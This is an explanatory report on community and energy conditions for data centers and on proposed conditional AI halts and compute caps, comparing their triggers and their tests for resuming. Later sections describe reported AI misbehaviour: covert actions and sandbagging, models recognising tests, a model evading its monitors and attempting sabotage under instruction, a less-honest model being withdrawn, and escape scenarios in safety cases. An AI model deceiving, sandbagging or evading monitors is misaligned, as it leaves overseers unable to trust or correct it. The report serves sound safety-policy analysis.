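A company can cut the emissions it reports by signing a contract for clean power, usually with a wind or solar farm. These contracts often match consumption over a whole year. A 100-megawatt site running constantly uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, and if solar panels average a quarter of their full output, 400 megawatts of them would produce the same amount. But they would produce far too much at noon and nothing at night, when the site would use whatever power the grid supplied. Hourly matching requires clean power in every hour the site operates. The site would need 1,200 megawatt-hours of batteries to cover twelve hours of darkness, nearly six times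 the storage for an average peak cutback, and it would still need another source of clean power for a cloudy week in January.

Companies also contract for clean energy faster than it gets built. Rich Powell, who leads the Clean Energy Buyers Association, says that corporate buyers have contracted for more than 127 gigawatts since 2014 and that at least 65.6 gigawatts of it is operating. Biz New Orleans' *CEBA Points to Tech Investment Behind Ratepayer Pledge* reports that he considers outdated permitting rules the biggest obstacle. Powell represents the buyers, so he has a reason to blame the government, but the gap of about 60 gigawatts does suggest that money isn't the only constraint.

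Nuclear plants can supply clean power around the clock. The fast option is to reopen a closed one. NextEra plans to restart a plant in Iowa as early as 2028, and part of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania will reopen to power Microsoft's data centers. But very few closed plants are in good enough condition to restart. Meta's target of 6.6 gigawatts of nuclear power is for 2035, and Amazon is still developing the small reactors it hopes to use.

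On-site gas turbines are quicker to install, so they are the obvious choice for a company in a hurry. They can resolve a complaint about the grid within months, but they create a new one about air pollution. At the Colossus site in Memphis, xAI used 35 "temporary" turbines without permits. Food & Water Watch cites estimates that each year they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, with a public health cost of $160 million. Peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site rose by almost 80%.

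Keeping old plants open is another quick way to get more power. PJM, the country's largest grid operator, covers a territory that runs from Washington to Chicago. In that territory, 60% of the scheduled retirements of oil, gas and coal plants were postponed or cancelled in 2025.

### Paying the neighbors

Some developers also offer money to the host community. New York's Community Investment Framework, a guide to these payments published on September 15, 2026, suggests that a developer invest at least $1 million in the community for every megawatt of demand on the utility. At that minimum, the developer of a 50-megawatt data center would pay $50 million, according to Infobae's *Nueva York fija en USD 1 millón por megavatio la inversión comunitaria* (2026). The developer and the town would negotiate the timing. The money could go to roads, water systems, housing, schools or child care. The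 developer would also make "good neighbor" commitments on water use, noise and lighting and report on them every year.

The framework is voluntary, and its benchmark is high compared with what other places have received. According to NJEDA's *Comprehensive Plan on Data Centers*, Google pays Cedar Rapids, Iowa, roughly $350,000 to $400,000 a year per building for 15 to 20 years, a total of at most about $8 million per building. Third Way reports that a developer in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, agreed to $20 million in total. The law firm Hodgson Russ told clients in *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* (2026) that the suggested amounts were significantly higher than usual.

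New York's economic development agency says the payments are justified because data centers create few local jobs. Stream Data Centers has proposed a 500-megawatt site in Genesee County with 125 permanent jobs. At the suggested rate, the company would owe the community $500 million, or $4 million per job.

A payment does not by itself make a data center quieter or cleaner. The watchdog group Reinvent Albany, in *Recommendations for ESD's Community Investment Framework for Governor's Data Center Moratorium* (2026), wanted the money to reduce the harm rather than become "goodies to buy off individual residents". Building Decarbonization Coalition (2026) and 46 other organizations asked the state to let the money pay for heat pumps, home batteries and rooftop solar, which would cut the energy bills that many people are protesting. The benchmark also counts demand on the utility, so a company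 that ran its own gas turbines could argue that it owed less, even though its neighbors would breathe more pollution.

### A 100-megawatt example

Food & Water Watch puts the price of the Stream project at $11.2 billion, or $22.4 million per megawatt. At that rate, a 100-megawatt data center would cost $2.24 billion, a rough baseline against which to compare the cost of these fixes.

The table covers five years, about as long as the first set of servers lasts. It assumes the site always draws its full 100 megawatts. The community payment comes from a published benchmark, and the other inputs are round guesses meant to be fairly high.

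| Item | Assumption | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Community payment | $1 million per megawatt | $100 million |
| Cleaner power | $40 extra per megawatt-hour | $175 million |
| Electricity for dry cooling | 10% more, at $100 per megawatt-hour | $44 million |
| Dry cooling equipment | $500,000 extra per megawatt | $50 million |
| **Total** | | **$369 million** |

The total is about 16% of the site's cost, and the community payment alone is 4.5%. Doubling all three guesses would raise the total to $638 million, or 28%. The percentages would be smaller if Stream's $11.2 billion leaves out some of the chips, which are often the most expensive part of an AI data center.

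An extra 16% is enough to move some projects to a cheaper state, but it probably wouldn't stop a company that badly needs the computing power and has few other places to build.

The example works much better for one site than for all of them. A single developer can often get clean power by paying $40 more, as the example assumes. But developers have asked New York's grid for about 9,000 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *New York State recommends demanding AI data centers pay $1 million*. If they all tried at once to buy clean power for every hour, they would bid up the price of the same few projects and wait in the same line for transformers.

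### Why the opponents may not be satisfied

Fixing one complaint often makes another worse. Dry cooling saves water but needs more electricity and noisier fans. Nuclear power cuts emissions but uses a lot of water. Gas turbines reduce the load on the grid but pollute the air. A developer with enough money can use wind, solar, batteries and dry cooling together, but that takes a lot of land, and the loss of farmland is another common complaint.

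Food & Water Watch objects to nearly every option. It opposes new gas plants, regards nuclear power as dangerous and expensive, and calls the idea that data centers should bring their own power a "delusion". It also objects to new wind and solar farms built for data centers, because the same farms could have replaced fossil fuel plants on the grid. By that reasoning, almost any large new user of electricity does harm until the whole grid is clean. No single developer can fix that, so a better contract would not satisfy someone who accepts the argument. The argument is weaker where the farms would never have been built without the data center's money.

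The group also makes demands unrelated to power or cooling. It wants public subsidies for data centers to end, and it wants AI rules covering jobs, the distribution of economic benefits, copyright, privacy, children, deepfakes and democracy. Its view matters because it called for a national freeze in October 2025, before Senator Sanders took up the idea, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*. Brookings finds similar worries among the wider public, including distrust of AI and fear that big technology companies have too much power. Utilities can't meet these demands, though Congress could meet some of them by passing a law. The group doesn't name loss of control of advanced AI as a subject for AI rules, although its list ends with "other issues".

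All this is good evidence that protests will continue after the engineering improves, but weaker evidence that freezes will last, because no freeze now in force requires the protesters to be satisfied before it can end.

### What money can do in two years

How quickly companies can meet a condition depends as much on its wording as on its subject. If a state required data centers to sign contracts covering their full share of grid costs, the large companies could comply within a year or so of regulators setting the rates, and they have already said they would. They could pay into a community fund immediately. New buildings could open with dry cooling, and sites that agree to use less power at peak hours could connect within about two years where local lines have spare capacity. Annual clean power contracts are also quick to sign, at least for the first buyers.

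However much they spend, developers can't reliably get new transmission lines or reactors built by the end of 2028. Nor can they guarantee that household bills will fall, since they control only some of the causes. A condition requiring clean power in every hour from plants already running could delay most large projects into the 2030s. People who want more time for alignment research would probably get a longer delay from that condition than from any freeze in force today.

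## What safety conditions have been proposed for lifting a compute cap or halt?

A strict clean-power condition could delay data centers for years without anyone learning anything about controlling AI. Several groups have instead proposed restrictions that last until AI is safe enough. Their proposals usually explain what would stop in much more detail than how it could start again.

A conditional halt stops AI development when a stated trigger occurs and lets it resume when developers pass a stated test. It has four parts: the trigger, what must stop, the test for resuming, and who judges the test. A beach closure has the same parts. A county closes a beach to swimmers when a water sample contains too many bacteria, and reopens it once the health department has taken two clean samples. Without the test and the judge, people would know why they couldn't swim but not when they could go back.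 Several AI proposals leave out the test, the judge, or both.

### Proposals to stop right away

The open letter of March 2023 set no condition for starting the pause, because its signatories wanted it to start immediately. The only condition for ending it was that at least six months had passed, which anyone could check.

The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 also has no trigger, but it requires both broad scientific consensus and strong public support before the ban is lifted. If every AI researcher were convinced and the public still objected, the ban would stay. The Statement doesn't name anyone to judge whether either condition is met, which is normal for a short text meant to collect signatures. A government that adopted it would have to decide whether "broad" means 60% of researchers or 95%, and whether employees of AI companies count, and these decisions could move the end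 of the ban by years.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed attempt to turn the Statement into law comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that thinks building superintelligence soon would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of a treaty that the United States and China would lead.

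The proposed halt begins when the agreement enters into force. The proposal rejects waiting for a warning sign because researchers can't reliably predict when a model will gain dangerous abilities. Once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to control who runs it, which takes more intrusive measures than controlling who trains models.

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no permission. Further training of existing models has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. The draft also bans research that advances toward superintelligence, with exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medical technology.

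The article on duration gives the agreement an unlimited term. In their explanation of the draft, Scher and colleagues write that they intend it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and they suggest what governments might require before lifting it:

- an alignment research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
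- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution.

Governments could also require progress on unemployment or the concentration of power. The details "remain open to debate", so a country could sign the agreement without settling what would end it.

The draft is much clearer about who judges. A technical body proposes changes to the thresholds, and an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, oversees that body. Either country can veto a change. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The veto makes the cap hard to weaken, but a country behind in AI could also use it to block an increase for reasons unrelated to safety, even if researchers everywhere agreed that the increase was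 safe.

The larger halt also contains a smaller, conditional one. If inspectors monitoring an approved training run notice worrying capabilities or behavior, the technical body can pause that run, or every run of the same type, until it considers them safe. This smaller halt has all four parts, although the test for lifting it is just the technical body's opinion.

Countries can also leave, but they must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable their large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues note that "unlimited" treaties don't always last, citing the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which the United States left in 2019.

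Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare for a halt of decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They write that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They doubt that AI could shorten the wait by doing the alignment research itself, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones would bring the danger that the halt is meant to prevent. Their agreement allows for a long halt that leaders can end early if alignment turns out to be easier than expected. This approach is reasonable if leaders can end the halt early, but each country's veto makes that less certain.

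### Justified confidence

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's earlier research agenda (Barnett and Scher, 2025), would let humanity lift a halt once it had "justified confidence that advanced AI development will not cause catastrophe". Requiring good grounds for that belief is stricter than requiring scientists to agree, as the Superintelligence Statement does, because a whole field can agree and be wrong. Barnett and Scher don't require public support. They expect reaching this confidence to take years or decades, and note that researchers have no theoretical roadmap for it yet.

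Barnett and Scher's agenda leaves open what should trigger a halt and who should decide. They want governments to first build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical and legal means to halt AI development on demand. It might then be used after a warning, such as an AI system's failed attempt to gain power. Acting too late could be fatal, but false alarms would be expensive, and they leave open how to balance the two risks. They name the United States government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of countries as possible authorities.

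Restricted activities would probably resume gradually. Narrow systems for biology and medicine could continue throughout a halt, and the list of permitted activities would grow as researchers came to understand AI better. Governments might also allow a single, closely monitored international project while the halt continued for everyone else.

### Proposals that wait for a trigger

The "Compute Pause Button" that Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed in September 2025 has the most measurable trigger, a limit on the compute used in training. They prefer compute to tests of dangerous abilities because such tests miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. An expert panel would still use tests of general ability to help revise the limit. If a developer matched an older model's performance with less compute, the panel could adjust the limit.

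The plan describes the halt as temporary, but its section on thresholds includes no test for ending it. Its proposal for "offline licensing" could include one. Each chip would have a fixed budget of calculations and would stop or slow sharply when the budget ran out, unless an authority renewed its license. The authority could refuse because of current risk levels. Anyone who wanted to keep training would have to apply for each renewal, so the default would favor stopping, but the authority would still need a standard for granting renewals.

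Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* summarizes the Conditional AI Safety Treaty as a proposal to pause AI when AI safety institutes (the government bodies that test AI models) determine that its risks, including loss of control, have become unacceptable. The full paper, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), also reviews other proposals made since 2023.

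The summary specifies what would trigger a pause and who would judge the risks, but it only implies the test for ending one. Presumably the pause would end when the institutes found the risks acceptable again. That is harder to determine than whether a beach can reopen, because a health department can sample the water while the beach is closed, but an institute can't test a model that nobody may train. It would have to judge the next model from older ones and from whatever alignment research had achieved during the pause.

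*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on a scheme for frontier developers, makes the test explicit. Developers pause when evaluations go badly and resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds. The paper offers four versions:

- Pausing is voluntary, and public pressure is the only enforcement.
- Developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions.
- One auditor tests the models of several developers, who all agree to pause if any model fails.
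- The law requires developers to run evaluations and to pause if they discover dangerous capabilities.

With a shared auditor, no company could advance while a competitor was paused, but a careful company would have to wait for a careless one to fix its model.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. As quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They requested the ability to slow down, but their request contains no trigger and no test for speeding up again.

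Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made his own case for pacing in a September essay. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, he thinks slower capability gains could provide an extra year or two for alignment, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and testing. This is an estimate of how much time companies could gain, not a result they would have to achieve before speeding up.

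AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published four tentative options a week after the employees' letter. The group is confident that strict pacing should begin at roughly the point it calls Automated Coder, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and some members would start strict pacing now.

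The simplest option is the pause described earlier, in which companies use all their compute to serve customers. The group treats it as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume. It would therefore end much as a city's data center freeze does, when officials finish writing the rules.

Another option divides each company's compute. At least 70% would serve outside customers and at least 25% would go to safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used that share for capability research would be paying for work its competitors could also use. The government could start with a safety share of only 5% and raise it once the research seemed to improve safety without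 adding too much capability.

A third option limits which models companies may use to automate AI research, for example by allowing only those that finished training at least nine months earlier.

The group would prefer a ceiling on risk, if regulators could implement it well. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would cause an existential catastrophe. The government would require the weighted average of their estimates to stay below a limit, such as 1% per company per month. A company over the limit could slow down, withdraw a misbehaving model, or switch to a less efficient but safer method. It could also present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The company would have to stay below the limit each time the assessors made new estimates.

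If three companies each stay exactly at the limit of 1% a month and their risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe is about 30% over a year (1 − 0.99^36) and 42% over eighteen months. The eighteen-month figure is close to the group's own example, in which the limit reduces the risk of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to around 40%. The group calls the limit "enormously high" and compares it with the American aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. In its example, 1% is the monthly average that the United States might manage while staying ahead of China, so the limit would have to be higher in the most dangerous months.

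AI Futures Project would relax the ceiling if China accelerated. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Because this release condition depends on a competitor's progress rather than on safety, it could allow American companies to take more risk when the danger had probably grown.

The ceiling also favors safety work that reduces near-term danger, because that is the only danger it measures. AI Futures Project admits that the ceiling may not encourage enough long-term alignment research, the work many supporters of a halt want time for.

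### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Trigger | What stops | Test for resuming | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 letter | None; starts at once | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months pass | Anyone with a calendar |
| Superintelligence Statement | None; starts at once | Developing superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | Not named |
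| MIRI draft agreement | Agreement enters into force | Training above 10^24 FLOP; research toward superintelligence | Several suggested, none fixed | United States and China, each with a veto |
| MIRI research agenda | Open question | Frontier development and deployment | Justified confidence that catastrophe won't follow | Open question |
| Compute Pause Button | A training run would pass the compute threshold | Training above the threshold | None given with the threshold | Expert panel revises the threshold |
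| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Institutes find the risks unacceptable | AI development | Implied: risks become acceptable again | AI safety institutes |
| Pausing after failed evaluations | A model does badly in evaluations | The developer's work, or several developers' work | Safety thresholds reached | Depends on the version |
| Pacing the Frontier letter | None in its request | Nothing yet | None in its request | Nobody yet |
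| Customers-only pause | Roughly Automated Coder | Improving frontier models | Government has rules for resuming | Government |
| Monthly risk ceiling | Roughly Automated Coder | Work that puts the company over the limit | Estimated risk falls below the limit | Outside assessors |

Proposals often set numerical limits on training but rarely include numerical tests for resuming it. This is partly justified, because nobody knows how researchers will solve alignment, or whether they will, and a precise test written in 2026 could measure the wrong thing. But if the test stays vague, whoever is in office when companies start pressing to resume will decide what it means.

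### A cap need not have anything to do with safety

A law or treaty that caps compute can include any release condition or none. It could fix the cap at 10^24 FLOP permanently, let it expire after five years, or raise it on a schedule, such as tenfold every January.

The nine-month rule for AI research is close to a schedule of this kind. If a company finishes training a model in January, it may use that model to automate research starting in October, whether or not anyone has found the model safe. The rule slows companies down and gives people time to notice problems, but it doesn't require anyone to fix them.

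A cap may also have to fall over time, because better algorithms get more capability from the same compute. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years to hold capability at today's level.

A campaigner can win a compute cap that has no safety condition for lifting it. Someone has to write that condition into the law separately, as they would for a construction freeze.

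### Raising a cap in steps

A cap has one big advantage over a freeze because regulators can raise it a little at a time, using what Finke calls a relaxation condition for each increase. When New York lifts its freeze, by contrast, applications for a 50-megawatt site and a one-gigawatt site can both go ahead on the same day.

The schedule below is invented. It starts at MIRI's proposed cap. A panel chosen by the participating governments judges each test. The last column shows how long a training run at the cap would take on a cluster that performs 10^20 calculations per second.

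| Step | Cap | What developers must show first | Length of a run at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^24 FLOP | Nothing | 2.8 hours |
| 1 | 10^25 FLOP | Auditors hide a harmful goal in each of 20 models, and developers find at least 19 | 28 hours |
| 2 | 10^26 FLOP | Models trained after step 1 run for a year without evading their monitors | 12 days |
| 3 | 10^27 FLOP | The panel accepts a safety case that a model trying to escape human control would fail | 116 days |

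If developers find only 17 of the hidden goals, the cap stays at 10^24 FLOP, customers keep using the models they have, and the developers improve their methods and try again. If developers pass steps 1 and 2 within four years but can't write a convincing safety case for step 3, they may train models with a hundred times the original compute, but the largest models remain prohibited.

An all-or-nothing halt can't produce that result. If it ended only when developers passed the step 3 test, everyone would still be limited to 10^24 FLOP. If it ended when they passed the step 1 test, developers could already train models of any size, even though that test covered only small ones.

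Lifting limits in steps also gives companies a reason to pay for safety research early, since each step they pass brings them some benefit within a few years. It also lets researchers study somewhat stronger models before anyone builds much stronger ones.

The main weakness is that each test examines existing models, but passing it permits models ten times larger. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it. They also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at capability levels where humanity couldn't recover from a failure. Smaller increases in size would help, but one of them would still produce the first dangerous model.

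Better algorithms get more out of the same compute, so each step raises effective compute by more than it raises the cap. If developers need two years to pass the first test, and algorithms improve threefold each year, the tenfold rise in the cap would increase effective compute ninetyfold. To keep that increase to tenfold, regulators could raise the cap only from 10^24 to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A schedule would therefore need a panel like the one Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, to recalculate each step just before it takes effect.

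Reversing an increase in the compute cap is harder than making one. If a model trained at 10^26 FLOP evaded its monitors, the panel could return the cap to 10^25 FLOP the same day, but the model would still exist. Governments would have to find every copy and stop people from running it, and a cap on training gives them no power to do that.

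## Could anyone tell when a safety condition had been met?

Before a panel can raise a cap, it has to know whether developers have passed the test. For many environmental conditions this is easy. Suppose a county lets a data center use 100,000 gallons of water a day. If the meter shows 103,000 gallons on Tuesday, the company and its opponents will agree that it broke the limit, even if they disagree about whether the limit was sensible. Power meters work just as well. Household bills are also easy to read, but it is harder to tell how much a data center added to them.

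There is no agreed way to measure alignment, partly because alignment concerns what a model would do in situations that haven't happened yet, including ones where it has much more power than it has today. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Metering a data center's water use doesn't have this problem, because reading the meter doesn't change the flow.

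### Testing what a model can do

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure whether a model could do serious harm if it tried or if someone told it to. For example, testers might ask it to break into a copy of a bank's network. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, companies design these tests to draw out a model's full abilities. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI described its tests for biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and for AI self-improvement as mature. It was still developing tests for sandbagging (doing badly on purpose) and for undermining safeguards, two abilities that could let a model defeat the other tests.

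If testers can't get a model to do anything dangerous however hard they try, its inclinations hardly matter. Capability tests are therefore the best evidence for raising a low cap, but they help less once a model is strong. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released that September, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Since OpenAI can't argue that Astra is too weak to do damage, it has to argue that the model won't try to or that the safeguards would stop it.

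### Testing how a model behaves

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, tested a way to make models more honest. Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, describes training OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert actions before acting. Covert actions include secretly breaking a rule and failing a test on purpose. Across 26 evaluations, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% after the training.

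The 0.4% figure may be too low for situations that a model believes are real. The models increasingly recognized that they were being tested, and often wrote this in their reasoning. When the researchers made the models more aware of being tested, covert actions fell, and when they reduced that awareness, covert actions rose. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness caused some of the improvement.

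Testers can reduce this problem by using realistic tasks. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of improvement on ordinary coding work, though the count excludes any misbehavior the monitor missed.

New kinds of models also fail in new ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks. A limited group inside the company used it before release and saw failures that the existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on those failures. This is a reasonable way to improve a coding agent, but it would not work for a failure nobody could recover from, because the test would come too late.

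Behavior tests are much better at showing that a model is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was less honest about its actions than GPT-6 Astra, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Finding this did not require a complete theory of alignment. If GPT-6.1 had got a perfect score, OpenAI would still have had to ask whether it was honest or had recognized the tests.

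There is better news about fixing failures that have already been found. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that automated AI researchers had mitigated all ten of the alignment failures they were given. If this holds up for more serious failures, alignment research could go much faster than people who expect a decades-long halt assume. But these ten failures were already known, and a panel deciding whether to lift a cap would also want to know about failures nobody has identified yet.

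### Looking inside a model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal numbers instead of its answers. They might find a pattern that becomes active when a prompt looks like a test, suppress the pattern, and see whether the model behaves worse. This approach is promising because the internal numbers may represent a goal that the model's answers conceal.

According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI has agreed to let Goodfire, an interpretability company, embed researchers who will analyze its models' internals. Their findings could strengthen a case for or against a particular model. But researchers can't yet identify every goal a large model is pursuing, so failing to find a harmful one doesn't show that there isn't one.

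### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A second AI system can read it and raise an alarm if, for example, the model writes that it plans to cheat. The chain of thought has been one of the most useful kinds of evidence because it can show why a model behaved well. In the Apollo study, the written reasoning showed that models suspected they were being tested.

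The evidence from this source got weaker in September 2026. Astra's system card reports a "substantial decrease" in how well its reasoning can be monitored, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it wrote there. Forkast reports control scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. A model that can control its reasoning can leave things out, so the higher score is bad for monitoring, although Forkast calls it an improvement.

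OpenAI also instructed Astra to evade its monitors, to test whether it could. Astra went undetected when it underperformed on purpose, and sometimes when it attempted sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol did.

So Astra did better on the behavior tests, but the evidence that would help explain why got worse. It may really be better aligned, but a good behavior score is weaker evidence of that when monitorability is lower. A panel deciding on the next cap would therefore have reason to be less confident after Astra than the headline results suggest.

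Part of the concern is about how companies build models. Astra uses a looped design, passing information through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything, so more of its reasoning may happen where nobody can read it. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, wants an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

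Training can also damage the evidence by accident. If the AI systems that grade a model's work can see its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns higher grades. OpenAI found that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs, and published an analysis arguing that monitoring the reasoning still worked. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with it. A release condition would need a lot of outside checking like this, but Redwood was reviewing evidence that OpenAI had chosen to publish.

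Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects current methods of auditing alignment to become less effective and models to become more aware of tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If he is right, a law that names today's tests could be out of date before anyone applies it.

### Putting the evidence together in a safety case

No single kind of evidence is enough, so some researchers want developers to combine several kinds in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that a safety case applies to a given context. A good case for running a model on computers with no internet connection does little to show that it is safe to sell to millions of customers.

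*Safety Cases* (2024) describes how to build a safety case. The developer specifies which outcomes would be unacceptable, then argues that the parts of the system are unlikely to cause them, either individually or together. A diagram links each claim to the claims that support it. The developer can also assign a probability to each claim and combine these into an overall estimate.

Suppose a developer estimates a 5% chance that a model tries to escape, a 10% chance that its sandbox (the isolated environment in which it runs) fails to hold it, and a 10% chance that the monitor misses the attempt. If the failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.05%. But a model capable enough to get out of the sandbox may also be capable enough to evade the monitor. If the monitor always misses an attempt that beats the sandbox, the chance is 0.5%. A developer who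 measured each safeguard carefully but assumed the failures were independent could therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of ten.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage when a model practices tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

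卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes three technical layers that a case would have to cover:

- Alignment training. The developer checks its training data and graders so that the model doesn't earn rewards for cheating, and tracks whether the model recognizes tests.
- Containment. The developer secures the sandbox and the computers around it, keeps attacking them to find holes, and stores records of what models did in a form that nobody can alter.
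- Monitoring. A live system catches known kinds of misbehavior, and the run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* adds that developers should block a run when a model's recognition of tests passes a set threshold, and hide the model's reasoning from automated graders.

Someone outside the training team would then look for weaknesses in the case and write a dissent report, which the team would have to answer. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each have a veto. Auditors would get enough access to check the claims. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermined the case, the company would pause the affected runs.

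This is much more specific than "broad scientific consensus", and a company that did all of it would be safer. As a condition for lifting a cap, it has several weaknesses. The people with vetoes work for the company that wants to continue. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model could satisfy them and still be unsafe to release. They also ask the monitor to catch misbehavior that is already known. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, worries in general about safety plans that work by listing risks. He praises the guidelines but thinks following every one would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

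By November OpenAI had started using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies heavily on sandboxes and security during training because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". These precautions are sensible, but a safety case based on them shows that a model is well contained, and a developer could pass it without making any progress on alignment. People who want a halt to last until researchers solve alignment would need to ask for a different kind of safety case.

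The dissent report also depends on employees who are willing to dissent. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases program. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but a government that relied on internal dissent would still want legal protection for the dissenters.

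### A permanent ban, or a matter of opinion?

This gives opponents of safety conditions a good argument. They can say that if nobody can verify that a condition has been met, a strict judge will never lift a halt meant to last "until it is safe", and a lenient one will lift it on a hunch.

The argument is partly right. Nobody today can describe what evidence would be sufficient for superintelligence, so a government that adopts Barnett and Scher's standard of justified confidence should expect a very long halt.

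But governments often have to act on expert opinion without proof. A drug regulator approves a medicine when trials persuade it that the benefits are worth the risks, without proof that the medicine will harm nobody. Most people don't call that standard a permanent ban or a hunch. AI safety is harder to judge than drug safety. Drug trials test the same drug that patients will take, and the regulator can withdraw it if patients fall ill. Alignment researchers have to draw conclusions about a model from weaker models, and may not get a chance to correct a mistake.

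### Partial milestones

A law could require one measurable achievement at a time rather than a finding that advanced AI is safe in general. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would focus on monitorability. Pachocki had suggested a week earlier that the milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

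OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. If those are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and a model at 0.8 gives it about 45%. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear when the logarithm is between 0.68 and 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. Developers could therefore agree to stop at 0.7 until they had a monitor that worked.

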